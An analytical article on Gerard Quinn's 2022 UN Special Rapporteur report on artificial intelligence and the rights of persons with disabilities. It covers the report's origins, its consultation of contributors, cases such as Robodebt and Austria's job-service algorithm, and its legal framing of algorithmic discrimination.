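# Gerard Quinn's 2022 UN report on AI and disability: origins, method and framing

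## Quinn's UN mandate and why he chose artificial intelligence

*Rights of persons with disabilities* (2021), by Gerard Quinn, is a United Nations report on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects disabled people. Quinn, an Irish law professor, wrote it as the UN's Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities and presented it to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva in March 2022. He meant to start a debate. He wrote that AI was spreading fast and could help disabled people a great deal, but that few had looked closely at how it might discriminate against them. Several UN reports share the same title, and this one is identified by its document symbol, A/HRC/49/52.

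### The office and the treaty

The Human Rights Council, the UN's main political body on human rights, has 47 member states elected by the General Assembly. The Council also appoints independent experts, who are not UN staff, to investigate a single subject or country. Many of them have the title Special Rapporteur. Judging by UN figures, 79 people held such posts at the end of 2021.

The Council created the disability post in June 2014 without a vote (UN Geneva, 2014). Each mandate lasts three years. Quinn worked under resolution 44/10, which renewed the mandate in July 2020, also without a vote. In *Rights of persons with disabilities* (2024), his successor, Heba Hagrass, described the job as three activities: writing to governments about alleged violations and defective laws, producing reports, and visiting countries at their governments' invitation. She counted 215 such communications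 and twelve visits in the first decade. The International Disability Alliance, a network of organizations of persons with disabilities, notes that the post covers every UN member state, whether or not it has ratified the disability treaty.

As Special Rapporteur, Quinn could interpret the law, recommend changes and raise a subject with the delegations in Geneva, but his reports were not binding. He could not order a government to withdraw software, fine its maker or award damages to someone it had harmed. The report's effect depended on what governments, courts and campaigners did with it. The wider subject has stayed on the agenda, and member states took up disability-inclusive digital technologies in the UN Human Rights Council's *The rights of persons with disabilities* (2026), a resolution of 30 March.

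The binding law is the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a treaty the General Assembly adopted in 2006. It binds the states that ratify it, and by late 2025 it bound 193 states and the European Union (United Nations, 2025). A separate group of experts, the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, monitors the Convention and publishes interpretations of it.

The Oireachtas' *Joint Committee on Disability Matters debate* (2020) records Quinn's explanation of the treaty to a committee of the Irish parliament in November 2020. He said the drafters did not want to create new rights, so they worked out what disabled people need to exercise the rights everyone has, such as those to education, employment and health. At first they expected to write something close to the Americans with Disabilities Act, a law on equal opportunities. Civil society groups then asked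 why society treated disabled people unequally in the first place, and the negotiations changed course. The resulting treaty strongly emphasizes what Quinn calls personhood: the right to make one's own decisions in law, and to live independently in the community. It also requires governments to consult disabled people and the organizations that represent them.

Much of Quinn's argument about AI relies on a few terms from this treaty. *Accessibility* is the duty to make products, places and services usable by disabled people as a group, before anyone asks. An employer who interviews applicants through a chatbot fails in this duty if the chatbot doesn't work with the screen readers that blind applicants use to hear the text on a screen. *Reasonable accommodation* is an adjustment for one person, which the employer must make unless it would impose an undue burden. If video-interview software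 misreads the face of an applicant with facial paralysis, the employer might offer that applicant an interview with a person instead.

*Inclusive equality* goes beyond identical treatment and requires society to change its own arrangements. An employer who took it seriously would ask why the company scores faces at all. Quinn's earlier report on armed conflict, *Rights of persons with disabilities* (2021), followed the Committee in dividing the idea into four elements: the autonomy of disabled people, respect for and accommodation of their difference, acceptance of disability as part of human diversity, and social support for all of these. He was blunter in Open Society Foundations' *Q&A*, an interview from early in his term: "Disability is often not about people, it's about choices societies make."

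### From the 2002 study to the mandate

Quinn had argued for both the treaty and the post long before he held the post. In *Human Rights and Disability* (2002), a study for the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), he and the German lawyer Theresia Degener examined how six existing human rights treaties worked for disabled people. The team read questionnaires from about 80 disability organizations and about 147 reports that states had filed under those treaties, according to the summary in OHCHR's *Human rights of persons with disabilities* (2002).

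The treaties covered disabled people, but states and monitoring committees seldom applied them to disability. Many governments still wrote about disability as a welfare matter when they reported on civil and political rights. Quinn and Degener found only about nine individual complaints on disability under the civil and political rights treaty, and its committee had ruled most of them inadmissible. They called the core problem "invisibility". Their remedies included a dedicated convention and a Special Rapporteur on the human rights of disabled people. They addressed the Special Rapporteur proposal to the Commission on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council replaced in 2006. The Council created the post in 2014, twelve years after the study.

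Biographies of Quinn, such as Just Security's *Gerard Quinn*, fairly credit the study with helping to launch the drafting of the Convention, although the General Assembly had already set up a committee in late 2001 to consider one. Quinn and Degener presented their preliminary findings in Geneva on 14 January 2002, to an audience that included more than 30 states. The study gave the delegates a legal case for going through with a convention when they needed one. Quinn repeated the findings at a conference in Dublin that February, and the UN filed the proceedings, *Towards a United Nations Convention* (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2002), among the contributions to the drafting committee.

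He then took part in negotiating the Convention, which he later applied to AI. According to Impact Iran's *Mr. Gerard Quinn* (2023), he led the delegation of Rehabilitation International, a non-governmental organization, in the 2004 UN working group. He was also the lead contact for the world's national human rights institutions, the independent public bodies that monitor rights within a country.

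### The programme of March 2021

The Council appointed Quinn in October 2020. *The Next UN Special Rapporteur on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, a notice from the Raoul Wallenberg Institute in Lund, where he held a chair, listed COVID-19, climate change and armed conflict among his priorities, but not AI.

Quinn set out the plan for his term in *Rights of persons with disabilities* (A/HRC/46/27), dated 19 January 2021. The UN also issued the 18-page plan in EasyRead, a simple-language format, which runs to 58 pages. He presented the plan to the Human Rights Council on 3 March, and UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council holds dialogue with Special Rapporteur* summarizes what he told the delegates.

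Quinn sorted his subjects into three groups. He placed COVID-19, climate change, armed conflict and extreme poverty under threats to all of humanity. Older people, indigenous people and prisoners fell under "hidden intersectionalities", where disability combines with another ground of exclusion. He grouped AI with independent living, access to culture and the role of regional organizations under specific rights and institutional issues.

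Nothing in the summary suggests that delegates pressed Quinn on AI. In its Department of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of Ireland* (2021), Ireland looked forward to his work on armed conflict but did not mention AI. In his closing remarks, Quinn said he would begin with the law of war, which he thought still treated disabled people in medical terms, and turn next to "artificial intelligence and inclusive equality". The summary does not explain why he put AI ahead of climate change or extreme poverty.

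Quinn explained his interest in AI later that year in his call for input, the public request for evidence that preceded the report. The European Disability Forum (2021), an umbrella body of disabled people's organizations, reproduced the call with its reply. Quinn pointed to the rapid worldwide deployment of AI and wanted to examine how it could advance disabled people's rights and, "equally important", how to identify, reduce and eliminate its potential to discriminate.

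A further motive seems likely, though Quinn did not offer it as one. He had long worried about prejudice that survives inside institutions after official attitudes have changed. He told the Irish parliamentarians that systems "harbour within them the DNA of old ways of thinking", which a crisis brings to the surface. His example in the Open Society interview was hospital care during the pandemic, when doctors without any malice relied on outdated frailty indexes to make hard choices about treatment. Machine learning raises a similar concern because a frailty index is a scoring rule, and machine-learning systems derive scoring rules from records of past decisions. Quinn wrote in the AI report that a hiring system that learns from discriminatory decisions will probably repeat them.

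The pandemic had also made digital systems an immediate concern for UN experts. In 2021 Quinn and the holders of eight other UN mandates issued a joint statement on digital rights. According to the digital rights organization Access Now (2021), they warned governments against using the pandemic as an excuse to rush into "digital transformation" without safeguards.

### Two reports a year

A Special Rapporteur reports once a year to the Human Rights Council and once a year to the General Assembly in New York. Quinn therefore produced six reports in his three years in office, including the opening plan.

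| Document | Subject | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| A/HRC/46/27 | Plan for his term | Human Rights Council, March 2021 |
| A/76/146 | Armed conflict | General Assembly, 2021 |
| A/HRC/49/52 | Artificial intelligence | Human Rights Council, March 2022 |
| A/77/203 | Military operations | General Assembly, 2022 |
| A/HRC/52/32 | Services for disabled people | Human Rights Council, March 2023 |
| A/78/174 | Peacebuilding | General Assembly, October 2023 |

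Quinn presented his reports on war and peace to the General Assembly, and those on AI and services to the Human Rights Council. His July 2021 report on armed conflict is the closest to the AI report in method. He based it on 39 replies to a questionnaire, and he again used the word from 2002 to describe the main problem, the invisibility, or relative invisibility, of disabled people in rules that others had developed over decades. With AI, he could raise this problem while governments were still writing the rules.

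Writers date the AI report to either 2021 or 2022, and both are defensible because UN documents are due before the session that considers them. The report is dated 28 December 2021, and the Council debated it on 14 March 2022, during a session that ran from 28 February to 1 April. The earlier date matters more for understanding the report because Quinn finished the text eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the harms he describes come mostly from software that sorts, scores or recognizes people.

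### What the UN had already published on AI

Quinn singled out one UN document in his call for input, OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (A/HRC/48/31), a report by Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights. It is dated 13 September 2021, six months after Quinn had announced that AI would be the subject after his next one, so it cannot have prompted his choice, but it gave him something to build on.

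Bachelet began with the large data sets that AI systems typically need, which give companies and governments a reason to collect and keep more personal information. The systems use this information to infer things about people, including their mental and physical condition, and officials may act on these inferences even though they are only probabilities. A small error rate does great damage when a system handles millions of cases. Biased data can lead to discriminatory decisions, and because many systems are opaque, the people affected struggle to find out what happened or to hold anyone responsible.

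All of this applies to disabled people, and some of it especially so. A guess about someone's health, for example, is often a guess about disability. But Bachelet's report takes its legal framework from general human rights law. Its list of grounds on which states may not discriminate in protecting privacy follows the 1966 civil and political rights treaty, which names race, colour, sex, language, religion and several others but covers disability only under "other status". The report cites the disability Convention's article on privacy in a footnote, alongside similar articles from other treaties. Quinn wanted to continue this work using that Convention as the standard.

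Quinn also cited eleven documents by UN experts in the AI report. Their mandates included education, extreme poverty, slavery and the rights of older people. One document was David Kaye's *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (2018), from which Bachelet had drawn her working definition of AI. The Special Rapporteur on racism had already approached the technology through discrimination, in a UN report on race and digital technologies (A/HRC/44/57) that set out the duty of states to prevent and remedy racial discrimination in such systems.

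Several bodies on Quinn's list had written specifically about disability. UNICEF had looked at children with disabilities in its work on AI. UNESCO's member states had just adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that rules out discrimination based on disability. The World Bank had published guidance on identity systems that disabled people can use and consulted disabled people in West Africa about biometric identification. The UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights had warned in 2020 that scientific products can discriminate when their makers ignore disabled people's needs.

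After this survey Quinn concluded that there had been "little detailed assessment" of how AI could help or harm the world's roughly one billion disabled people, which he called "a major gap". His own list shows that UN bodies had mentioned disability repeatedly, but usually as one concern among many. The gap was narrower outside the UN. Quinn cited *Plug and Pray?*, a 2018 European Disability Forum study of AI and other new technologies from a disability perspective.

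## The consultation and what contributors asked for

Quinn relied mostly on written evidence. The pandemic kept him from visiting any country in 2020 or 2021 and forced him to postpone a trip to Botswana. He met diplomats, academics and disabled people's organizations during 2021, but he does not mention AI in his account of them. The call for input was therefore the main way for outsiders to tell him about particular systems and the people they affected.

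### The call for input

The call was public by 3 October 2021, when Disability Rights Agenda, an Armenian non-governmental organization, reposted it in full (*Call for Inputs*, 2021). Contributors had until 6 p.m. on 3 November. Quinn preferred replies of up to 2,500 words and accepted them only in English. The UN would publish replies that arrived in an accessible format, unless the sender objected. The instructions still gave the e-mail subject line from his previous inquiry, which was on armed conflict.

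Quinn named five areas of life he wanted to cover: disabled people's dealings with the state, their position as customers, their position as workers, their access to education and information, and independent living. He issued three questionnaires. Questionnaire A was for states, B was for national human rights institutions and civil society, including organizations of persons with disabilities, and C was for companies, trade bodies and universities that develop the technology. Anyone could send a free-standing paper instead.

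The European Disability Forum reproduced Questionnaire B in its reply. Quinn first asked about benefits, including how far public and private bodies used AI in a way that "allows persons with disabilities to better engage positively in society". His examples included tax-fraud monitoring, border control, online pricing and dismissal procedures. He then asked about risks and "any formal complaints, official investigations, and related jurisprudence". He also asked respondents to list the relevant laws and "explain the effectiveness of these laws, codes and regulatory mechanisms". Finally, he asked how far policymakers consulted disabled people and included them "on the same basis as others".

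Contributors had only a few weeks and 2,500 words to answer these questions. Castan, Olivares Jones and Walker (2021) wrote 41 pages for the Castan Centre for Human Rights Law at Monash University in Australia, titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, but left out the questions on complaints and consultation, citing "time constraints".

### What contributors asked for

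Quinn counted 35 contributions. Contributors also posted five of them on their own websites, but these five come from Europe, the United States and Australia, so they are a poor guide to the other thirty.

The European Disability Forum answered the question about benefits with a long list of products, including a Microsoft app that describes a blind user's surroundings and Facebook's automatic descriptions of photographs. Nearly all the examples came from companies or from disabled people's own use of ordinary phones and computers. The Forum had much less evidence of public authorities using AI in ways that benefit disabled people. It took this as a gap in information, not as proof that authorities did nothing.

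The Forum asked for a mandatory accessibility requirement covering all AI. The EU was then drafting its AI regulation, and the draft left accessibility to voluntary codes for lower-risk systems. It did not mention the Convention or the European Accessibility Act, a 2019 EU law that sets accessibility requirements for a range of products and services, including those that public bodies buy. For example, if a city's transport service uses AI to provide live travel information, both passengers and disabled staff must be able to use the system.

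The Forum also wanted the EU to prohibit many uses of AI in hiring, education, public benefits, policing and border control that the draft classed as high risk but still allowed. It argued that these uses would amplify discrimination. It saw a problem with consent too. Guardianship laws across Europe treat many people with intellectual or psychosocial disabilities as legally incapable of consenting to the use of their data, so they cannot refuse it either.

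The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Inputs* (2021), a letter from a technology policy group in Washington and Brussels co-signed by three American disability rights organizations, is gloomier. It argues that automated decision-making saves effort by handling cases in a standard way, while the needs of disabled people differ widely even within one category of disability. In its examples, state agencies use software to set how many hours of home care someone receives, and employers use it to screen résumés, where it may mark down an applicant for a gap caused by medical leave. Lenders and landlords then look at employment history, so a bad decision in one area can lead to another elsewhere.

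The two organizations differed over automatic captions. The European Disability Forum listed them as a benefit but warned that they were not yet accurate enough for full participation. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that they can leave viewers worse off, because hosts who switch them on stop paying for accurate ones. Neither disputed the error rate, but the Forum compared automatic captions with having none, while the Center compared them with accurate captions.

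The American groups also urged Quinn to condemn automated decisions that take away the care people need to live at home, and AI that makes biased school discipline worse. They wanted him to state that automation does not relieve governments of their duty to protect disabled people's access to justice.

Both Australian replies dwelt on the Robodebt scandal. One came from Coco, Harpur and colleagues, ten researchers at a national centre on automated decision-making. Paul Henman led their submission, according to the University of Queensland's *Understanding the impact of automated technologies* (2021). Under the scheme, from 2016 the government compared the fortnightly earnings that welfare recipients had declared with an average drawn from their annual tax records. If a casual worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second, averaging made it look as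 if they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights in which they truthfully declared nothing. Officials presumed a debt and left the recipient to disprove it.

More than 400,000 people received notices. Castan and colleagues quoted the Federal Court, which called the scheme "a shameful chapter" when approving a settlement they put at A$1.8 billion. The calculation needed no machine learning, but Quinn's call also covered automated decision-making. According to Coco and colleagues, the scheme fell heavily on disabled people partly because the test for the disability pension is strict and many who fail it live on other payments. The agency also sent notices to clients marked as vulnerable in its files, often people with mental health conditions. Coco and colleagues noted that appeals are a poor remedy for an error built into the whole system because they deal with one decision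 at a time. They wanted new legal codes and open publication of the government's code.

A second Australian case involved the national disability insurance scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. Applicants had been proving their needs with evidence from their own specialists. The government proposed a three-hour interview with a contractor they had never met, and an algorithm would use the result in setting their funding. Coco and colleagues reported that the plan involved more than 400 standard profiles, each with a presumptive budget. Disabled people campaigned against what they called "robo planning", and the government dropped it in July 2021.

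Castan and colleagues were also worried about machines replacing human care. They accepted that digital services could reach people in remote areas, but only as an addition to face-to-face support. They based this on the Convention's right to make one's own decisions, reasoning that disabled people must therefore have a real choice between a person and a machine, and that a government may not make the machine the default.

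Most contributors wanted developers to involve disabled people in design, but one of the Australian examples shows that a project can do this and still fail. The insurance agency consulted disabled people widely before developing a chatbot called Nadia, voiced by the actress Cate Blanchett. It spent A$3.5 million and abandoned the project in 2017 after field tests, because the errors were too risky for the people who would rely on it. Coco and colleagues blamed immature technology and limited training data. They used the researcher Jutta Treviranus's picture of a population as a starburst, in which about 80% of people cluster near the middle and the rest are scattered towards the edges. Systems that learn from data work well for the cluster and badly for the outliers, many of whom are disabled. Consultation can tell designers what the outliers need, but it does not produce the data to train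 these systems. Coco and colleagues kept co-design as their first demand and added human involvement in decisions and a process for finding errors, correcting them and compensating for them.

The Swedish Disability Rights Federation, which represents 49 organizations with about 400,000 members, endorsed the European Disability Forum's positions in its *Input*. Its staff had asked public agencies, civil society groups and researchers for anything on AI policy that dealt with disability, but almost none of the documents they found mentioned disability. Sweden's public employment agency hoped to use AI to personalize support, based on up to 60 variables, but the Federation could not judge the effect on disabled jobseekers without independent research. Asked whether policymakers consulted disabled people, it answered, "We are not consulted." It requested laws against algorithmic discrimination,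 human rights assessments before new technology comes into use, and funding so that disability organizations could take part.

Much less is known about what states and companies sent. Quinn cited a reply from Chile to support a sentence on eye-tracking and voice-recognition software. He cited no company replies, and general web searches turn up none. Companies may still have replied. Quinn directed readers to a UN web page with all the contributions, where this can be checked.

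### The Austrian job-service algorithm

Quinn's most instructive use of a reply concerns Austria. Its public employment service began work in 2016 on a statistical model of each jobseeker's chances of finding work. According to a Supreme Administrative Court judgment, Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the service intended to make advisers use the model from 1 January 2021. Quinn wrote that the score gave candidates with disabilities a negative weighting, and that the agency gave them fewer resources and less support as a result. He took this from a 2019 article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems. The Austrian Ombudsman replied that the tool was on hold until the Supreme Administrative Court ruled.

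The litigation outlasted Quinn's time in office. Austria's data protection authority had stopped the project in August 2020 and demanded a legal basis for it, according to the German news site Netzpolitik's *Schlagwort: Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*. The Federal Administrative Court then lifted the ban, as Netzpolitik's *Schlagwort: Automated Decisionmaking* reports. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the employment service, finding that the tool did not breach the EU's data protection regulation and that advisers had kept full authority over decisions, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025). By then the service had already had to delete the data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* describes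 the project as dead.

The authority stepped in more than four months before the tool was due to become compulsory. Quinn wrote as though the agency had already been giving disabled jobseekers less support, but it is safer to read this as a description of how the tool was designed than of what happened to anyone.

The court's ruling also does not answer Quinn's objection. He was worried about discrimination, which is a separate legal question from the data protection law the judges applied. Their finding about the advisers relates to his more general warning that a human may be "nominally placed" between a machine and its effects and accept the output uncritically. Coco and colleagues cited a 2010 review of British disability benefits in which officials followed a contractor's computer-generated recommendations in 98% of cases. That figure alone does not show whether officials accepted the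 recommendations uncritically or checked them and found them sound. Finding out would require examining how the officials reached their decisions.

### From the call to the final text

The third and last reply that Quinn credited, in a text with 59 footnotes, is about schools. He cited an unnamed respondent who had described AI deciding how educational opportunities are distributed, and his footnote links to Chile's school admissions website.

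Quinn made more use of contributors' earlier publications, citing the European Disability Forum's *Plug and Pray?* and the Center for Democracy & Technology's 2020 report on hiring. He also named both organizations, and the Australian research centre, among those campaigning on the subject. In its reply, the European Disability Forum had recommended a study by Equinet (the network of European equality bodies), a paper on consumers that had just appeared in October 2021, and *Disability, Bias, and AI* by Meredith Whittaker and colleagues. Quinn cited all three in his footnotes. He may have found them through the replies, although anyone researching the subject could have found these works.

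Quinn did not mention Robodebt, Nadia, the disability insurance assessments, the European Accessibility Act or predictive policing. He did warn that service providers might use AI to do without human carers, but he cited a European Parliament resolution for this. He took up several of the contributors' demands in general form. He told states to buy only AI systems that comply with human rights, and to help disabled people's organizations build the capacity to monitor the technology. He did not condemn particular practices, as the American groups had asked him to do. On welfare benefits, for instance, he wrote that it was "crucial" that AI systems not improperly deny people support.

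Quinn kept the five areas of life from the call and used them to organize his account of AI's general impacts. His other two plans changed more. In the call he expected to propose "red lines" prohibiting harmful uses, but the phrase does not appear in the final text. He instead recommended that national regulations explicitly prohibit "discriminatory and harmful uses or impacts", and that states consider a moratorium on the riskiest systems. A red line would have banned a specific use, whereas under this prohibition each government must decide which uses are discriminatory, which is usually the point in dispute.

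He had also expected to propose a three-stage cycle.

| Stage | What the call envisaged | Nearest recommendation in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Identify the technologies in use and test whether existing law protects disabled people | Research on uses and effects, done with disabled people's organizations, and impact assessments by companies |
| Action | Adopt an action plan to close the gaps | Separate recommendations on regulation, procurement, education and capacity-building |
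| Assessment | Monitor the plan, evaluate it and change course where necessary | States to consider reporting their progress to UN bodies |

Quinn's final recommendations include most of the individual measures but not the cycle, under which a government would have checked its laws before choosing measures and later reviewed whether those measures had worked. Quinn did not explain the change. He arranged the recommendations by addressee, with separate lists for states, companies, national human rights institutions and UN bodies, and a cycle common to all of them would have been hard to fit in.

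### Limits of the method

Replies were due 55 days before the date on the finished report. At the preferred length, the 35 replies would total fewer than 90,000 words, which a small team could read in that time. The schedule is therefore not evidence that Quinn neglected them. Nor is the small number of credits in the 20-page report, since a writer can learn from a reply without citing it. However, the timetable left little time to ask contributors follow-up questions or check what they had reported.

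The language rule is harder to defend. Contributors needed English, and Questionnaire B also called for a good knowledge of law and policy. The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote in its reply that community organizers and self-advocates without institutional ties are largely shut out of AI policymaking. A call in this form was unlikely to bring many of them in. The number of replies was also modest. Quinn had received 39 on armed conflict, and a UN study in 2025 drew 59. He made no country visits, so he depended on published research, much of it from Europe and the United States. Quinn himself cited a World Health Organization warning that AI health systems trained on data from rich countries may fail in poorer ones.

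None of this weakens Quinn's legal argument, which he drew from the text of the Convention. But his negative findings are less certain. He reported finding no national legislation, beyond initiatives he had already mentioned, aimed specifically at protecting disabled people from algorithmic discrimination, and no national AI strategy that put particular emphasis on their rights. An inquiry conducted in English could easily miss such laws or strategies.

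He also wrote that there had been "only a handful" of formal complaints, investigations or legal actions over discrimination by AI systems against disabled people. The replies give little basis for drawing conclusions from that. Castan and colleagues skipped the question, the European Disability Forum referred him to Equinet, and the Swedish Disability Rights Federation knew of no case in Sweden that concerned disability. The Federation's answer on recruitment contained a possible explanation for the small number. It asked how people could know that an algorithm had excluded them if they did not know the algorithm existed.

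## Quinn's case that AI is a question of equal treatment

Quinn put discrimination "front and centre", whereas discussions of technology and disability usually begin with accessibility, such as whether a blind person can use a phone or a deaf person can follow a video. He accepted that AI raises accessibility problems too, but he was mainly worried about what it does to disabled people, including those who never use the system that judges them. An applicant may find an online job application easy to complete and still be rejected because of how software scores the answers.

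Eighteen months after finishing the report, Quinn (2023), in *Statement by Mr. Gerard Quinn*, told the states that had ratified the Convention that his subject was neither "the traditional privacy agenda", although he thought privacy important, nor the digital inclusion agenda of making existing technology more widely available. He used web accessibility law as his example of acting too late. He said disabled people had lost out when the internet spread in the 1990s and had been "playing catch-up" ever since.

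The choice also matters in law. The Convention's monitoring committee explained in General Comment No. 6, its 2018 interpretation of equality under the treaty, that states may introduce accessibility gradually but the duty not to discriminate applies at once. A government can therefore answer a complaint about inaccessible systems by saying that the work will take a few more years, but it cannot answer a charge of discrimination that way.

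### Equality in the Convention

Article 5 of the Convention prohibits all discrimination on the basis of disability. The treaty defines discrimination by its "purpose or effect", so nobody has to prove that an employer or programmer meant harm. States must also eliminate discrimination by private companies, which build and use much of the software that concerned Quinn.

The Committee contrasts inclusive equality with formal equality, which means treating people in similar situations alike. Formal equality can help counter prejudice but doesn't help someone whose situation differs. Inclusive equality adds four dimensions. The Committee's wording of them differs from Quinn's paraphrase in his report on armed conflict. The hiring questions in the table are illustrations.

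| Dimension | What the Committee means | A question for an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Redistributive | Addressing social and economic disadvantage | Does the software penalize people for having been out of work? |
| Recognition | Combating stigma and respecting dignity | Does it treat a disability as a sign of poor performance? |
| Participative | Including people fully in society | Did disabled people help to choose and test it? |
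| Accommodating | Making space for difference | Can an applicant take the test another way? |

The Committee also describes several forms of discrimination, two of which are especially relevant to software and can both arise in an automated hiring test. The first is indirect discrimination, in which a rule looks neutral but disproportionately harms disabled people. The Committee gives the example of an employer who invites a candidate with restricted mobility to a job interview on the second floor of a building without a lift. The second is the denial of reasonable accommodation, which the Convention itself counts as discrimination.

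### From old records to no remedy

Quinn described a chain that begins with records of past decisions and ends with a person who has no remedy. The example of a timed online test, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how it works.

Suppose an insurer buys an aptitude test for claims handlers. The vendor builds the scoring model from the test results and performance ratings of 400 current employees. None of them is blind, because the insurer has never hired a blind claims handler.

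The model derives a profile of a standard good employee from the records. The best-rated staff finished the 40 questions in about 20 minutes and the others took longer, so the model deducts a point for every minute beyond 20. The pass mark is 30.

| Applicant | Correct answers | Minutes taken | Score with time penalty | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 31 | 20 | 31 | 31 |
| Blind, using a screen reader | 36 | 32 | 24 | 36 |

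The blind applicant knew more but failed because her software had to read every question and answer aloud. The time penalty may be a good predictor for the 400 people in the records. Quinn made the same point about credit scoring, using research from *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (Binns and Kirkham, 2021). In financial models, correct capitalization in loan applications had predicted lower credit risk. Scoring people this way could unfairly lower the score of someone whose disability affects their writing, even though their capitalization has no bearing on whether they will repay.

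Extra time would be an ordinary accommodation, but the applicant has nobody to ask for it. The link arrives by e-mail, the clock starts when she opens it, and the system rejects her before any employee sees her name. In his speech, Quinn called reasonable accommodation "the jewel in the crown of international disability law" and said machine decisions can side-step it altogether.

The rejection comes with no reason, and the vendor keeps its formula confidential. The insurer doesn't know who used a screen reader either. Quinn noted that organizations sometimes delete such data, or never collect it, because of data protection concerns, which can make discrimination nearly impossible to establish later. The discrimination won't be visible in overall figures. If 10 of 1,000 applicants use screen readers and one of them passes, while 500 of the other 990 pass, the overall pass rate is 50.1%. It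 would be 50.5% if both groups had passed at the same rate. In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) warned that aggregate measures hide poor results for small groups. They also identified completion time as a risk for people who use screen readers, though their examples were systems that try to separate humans from bots and honest online workers from spammers.

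The applicant may well have a legal claim, but in practice she has no remedy because she probably thinks she did badly on the test.

The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on anyone in the example being prejudiced. The insurer's best defence would be that claims handlers need to work fast. The insurer would then have to show that the time someone takes on an unfamiliar test with a screen reader predicts their speed at work, on software they know. It could also have easily avoided the problem for this applicant, even with the same data and model, by naming a contact person in the invitation and offering an untimed version of the test. Quinn suggested alternative tests and a parallel hiring track without algorithms, which would be used for a share of all candidates so that it carried no stigma.

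### Accommodation before anyone asks

Quinn wanted employers to think about accommodation before a disabled person applies. He wrote that the duty to accommodate "may have an anticipatory dimension" where a company can reasonably foresee the effect of a screening or interview tool. He cited General Comment No. 6 for his general account of equality and accommodation, but not for this point.

The Committee treats foresight as part of accessibility, which it calls an *ex ante* duty because it applies before any particular person needs it. Reasonable accommodation is *ex nunc* because it begins when an individual needs access. The Committee goes some way towards Quinn's position, since the duty to accommodate can apply without a request if the employer "should have realized" that the person had a disability that might require accommodation. If the test platform detected a screen reader, the insurer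 arguably should have realized this. But the rule concerns an actual applicant and doesn't oblige the insurer to redesign the test for people who may never apply.

A narrower version of Quinn's claim is sound. The Committee requires employers to discuss accommodations with the person concerned, and an employer can't do this if its hiring process gives applicants no one to talk to, so it must give them some way to ask for accommodations before it uses software to decide. To argue for changes to the test itself, Quinn would have done better to rely on the ban on indirect discrimination, which applies immediately and doesn't depend on a request.

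### Trade secrets and article 30

To address secrecy, Quinn drew on Article 30 of the treaty, which covers cultural life. Its third paragraph requires states to ensure that intellectual property laws are not "an unreasonable or discriminatory barrier" to cultural materials. Quinn suggested that the principle extends beyond culture. As a precedent, he cited the Marrakesh Treaty, which dealt with copyright restrictions on accessible versions of printed works for blind people and others who cannot read print. He saw no reason in principle why states could not rebalance intellectual property elsewhere.

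States could agree to do so, but article 30 doesn't require it. The Marrakesh Treaty was a separate agreement that states had to negotiate, and it helps people who want to read a protected work. A rejected applicant wants to inspect a confidential formula, which is mostly a matter of trade secrecy. Quinn introduced the wider reading with "It is suggested", but sixteen paragraphs later, without adding an argument, he wrote that states "certainly have ample space" under article 30.

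His supporting examples are also weaker than they look. He cited *Thaler* on the confidentiality of code, but that English case was about whether a patent application can name an AI system as the inventor. He also cited the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada as an example of rules keeping digital products confidential. That agreement restricts government demands for source code, but lets regulators and courts require the code for a specific investigation.

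Article 5 is a firmer basis for the same demand. It obliges states to guarantee disabled people "equal and effective legal protection against discrimination". A state could reasonably conclude that protection isn't effective if victims can never obtain the evidence, and so it could require companies to show their systems to a court or regulator.

### Whether more data would help

Quinn was at one point cautious about the common belief among developers that more representative data will remove bias, because one must also understand how a system reaches its decisions. Later he was more hopeful. He called a data set that fully represents the diversity of disability "challenging, but not impossible", and he told companies to make their data much more realistic. He gave no example of a fully representative data set.

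Researchers had already given reasons for doubt. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, argued that disability differs from age, gender or race because disabilities, and the ways people adapt to them, vary so much. Guo and colleagues added that a system may treat disabled people as outliers even when the data include them, and asked whether developers could ever know they had covered every relevant group. Collecting the data may also expose people's disabilities, and some people with intellectual disabilities may be unable to give informed consent.

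The doubters have the stronger argument about full representation. In the insurer's case, adding a few screen-reader users to the 400 records would barely change the time penalty. The model would need data on which applicants used a screen reader, and those applicants would have to disclose it.

Disclosing a disability also carries risks. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, asked large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to choose between job candidates with the same gender, race, qualifications and experience. They used jobs, such as cashier and software developer, in which the employment rates of disabled and non-disabled people differ only slightly. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability over those who disclosed one, and also preferred them to candidates who declined to answer.

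Quinn's more modest recommendation still holds despite these objections. Better data can reveal known failures even if it can't prevent unknown ones, and Guo and colleagues wanted inclusive data for testing systems as well as training them. They also noted that developers had succeeded in recognizing deaf speakers' speech by building custom models for individual users. But they warned that this could create a two-tier system in which the general model works for most people and everyone else has to train their own.

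### Whether non-discrimination is enough

Quinn himself had warned against expecting too much from non-discrimination. He told Open Society Foundations that advocates in the late 1980s and early 1990s had assumed that non-discrimination and equality of opportunity would solve all their problems. "We put all our eggs in one basket," he said. The Convention's drafters went further, and a critic could fairly ask whether the AI report again relies too heavily on non-discrimination.

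Bennett (2019) had made a similar criticism of AI research in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, using two case studies of computer-vision tools meant to help disabled people. She argued that a narrow concern with fairness can strengthen the medical gatekeepers who already hold power over disabled people, or benefit more privileged disabled people at the expense of others. She wanted researchers to think about justice instead.

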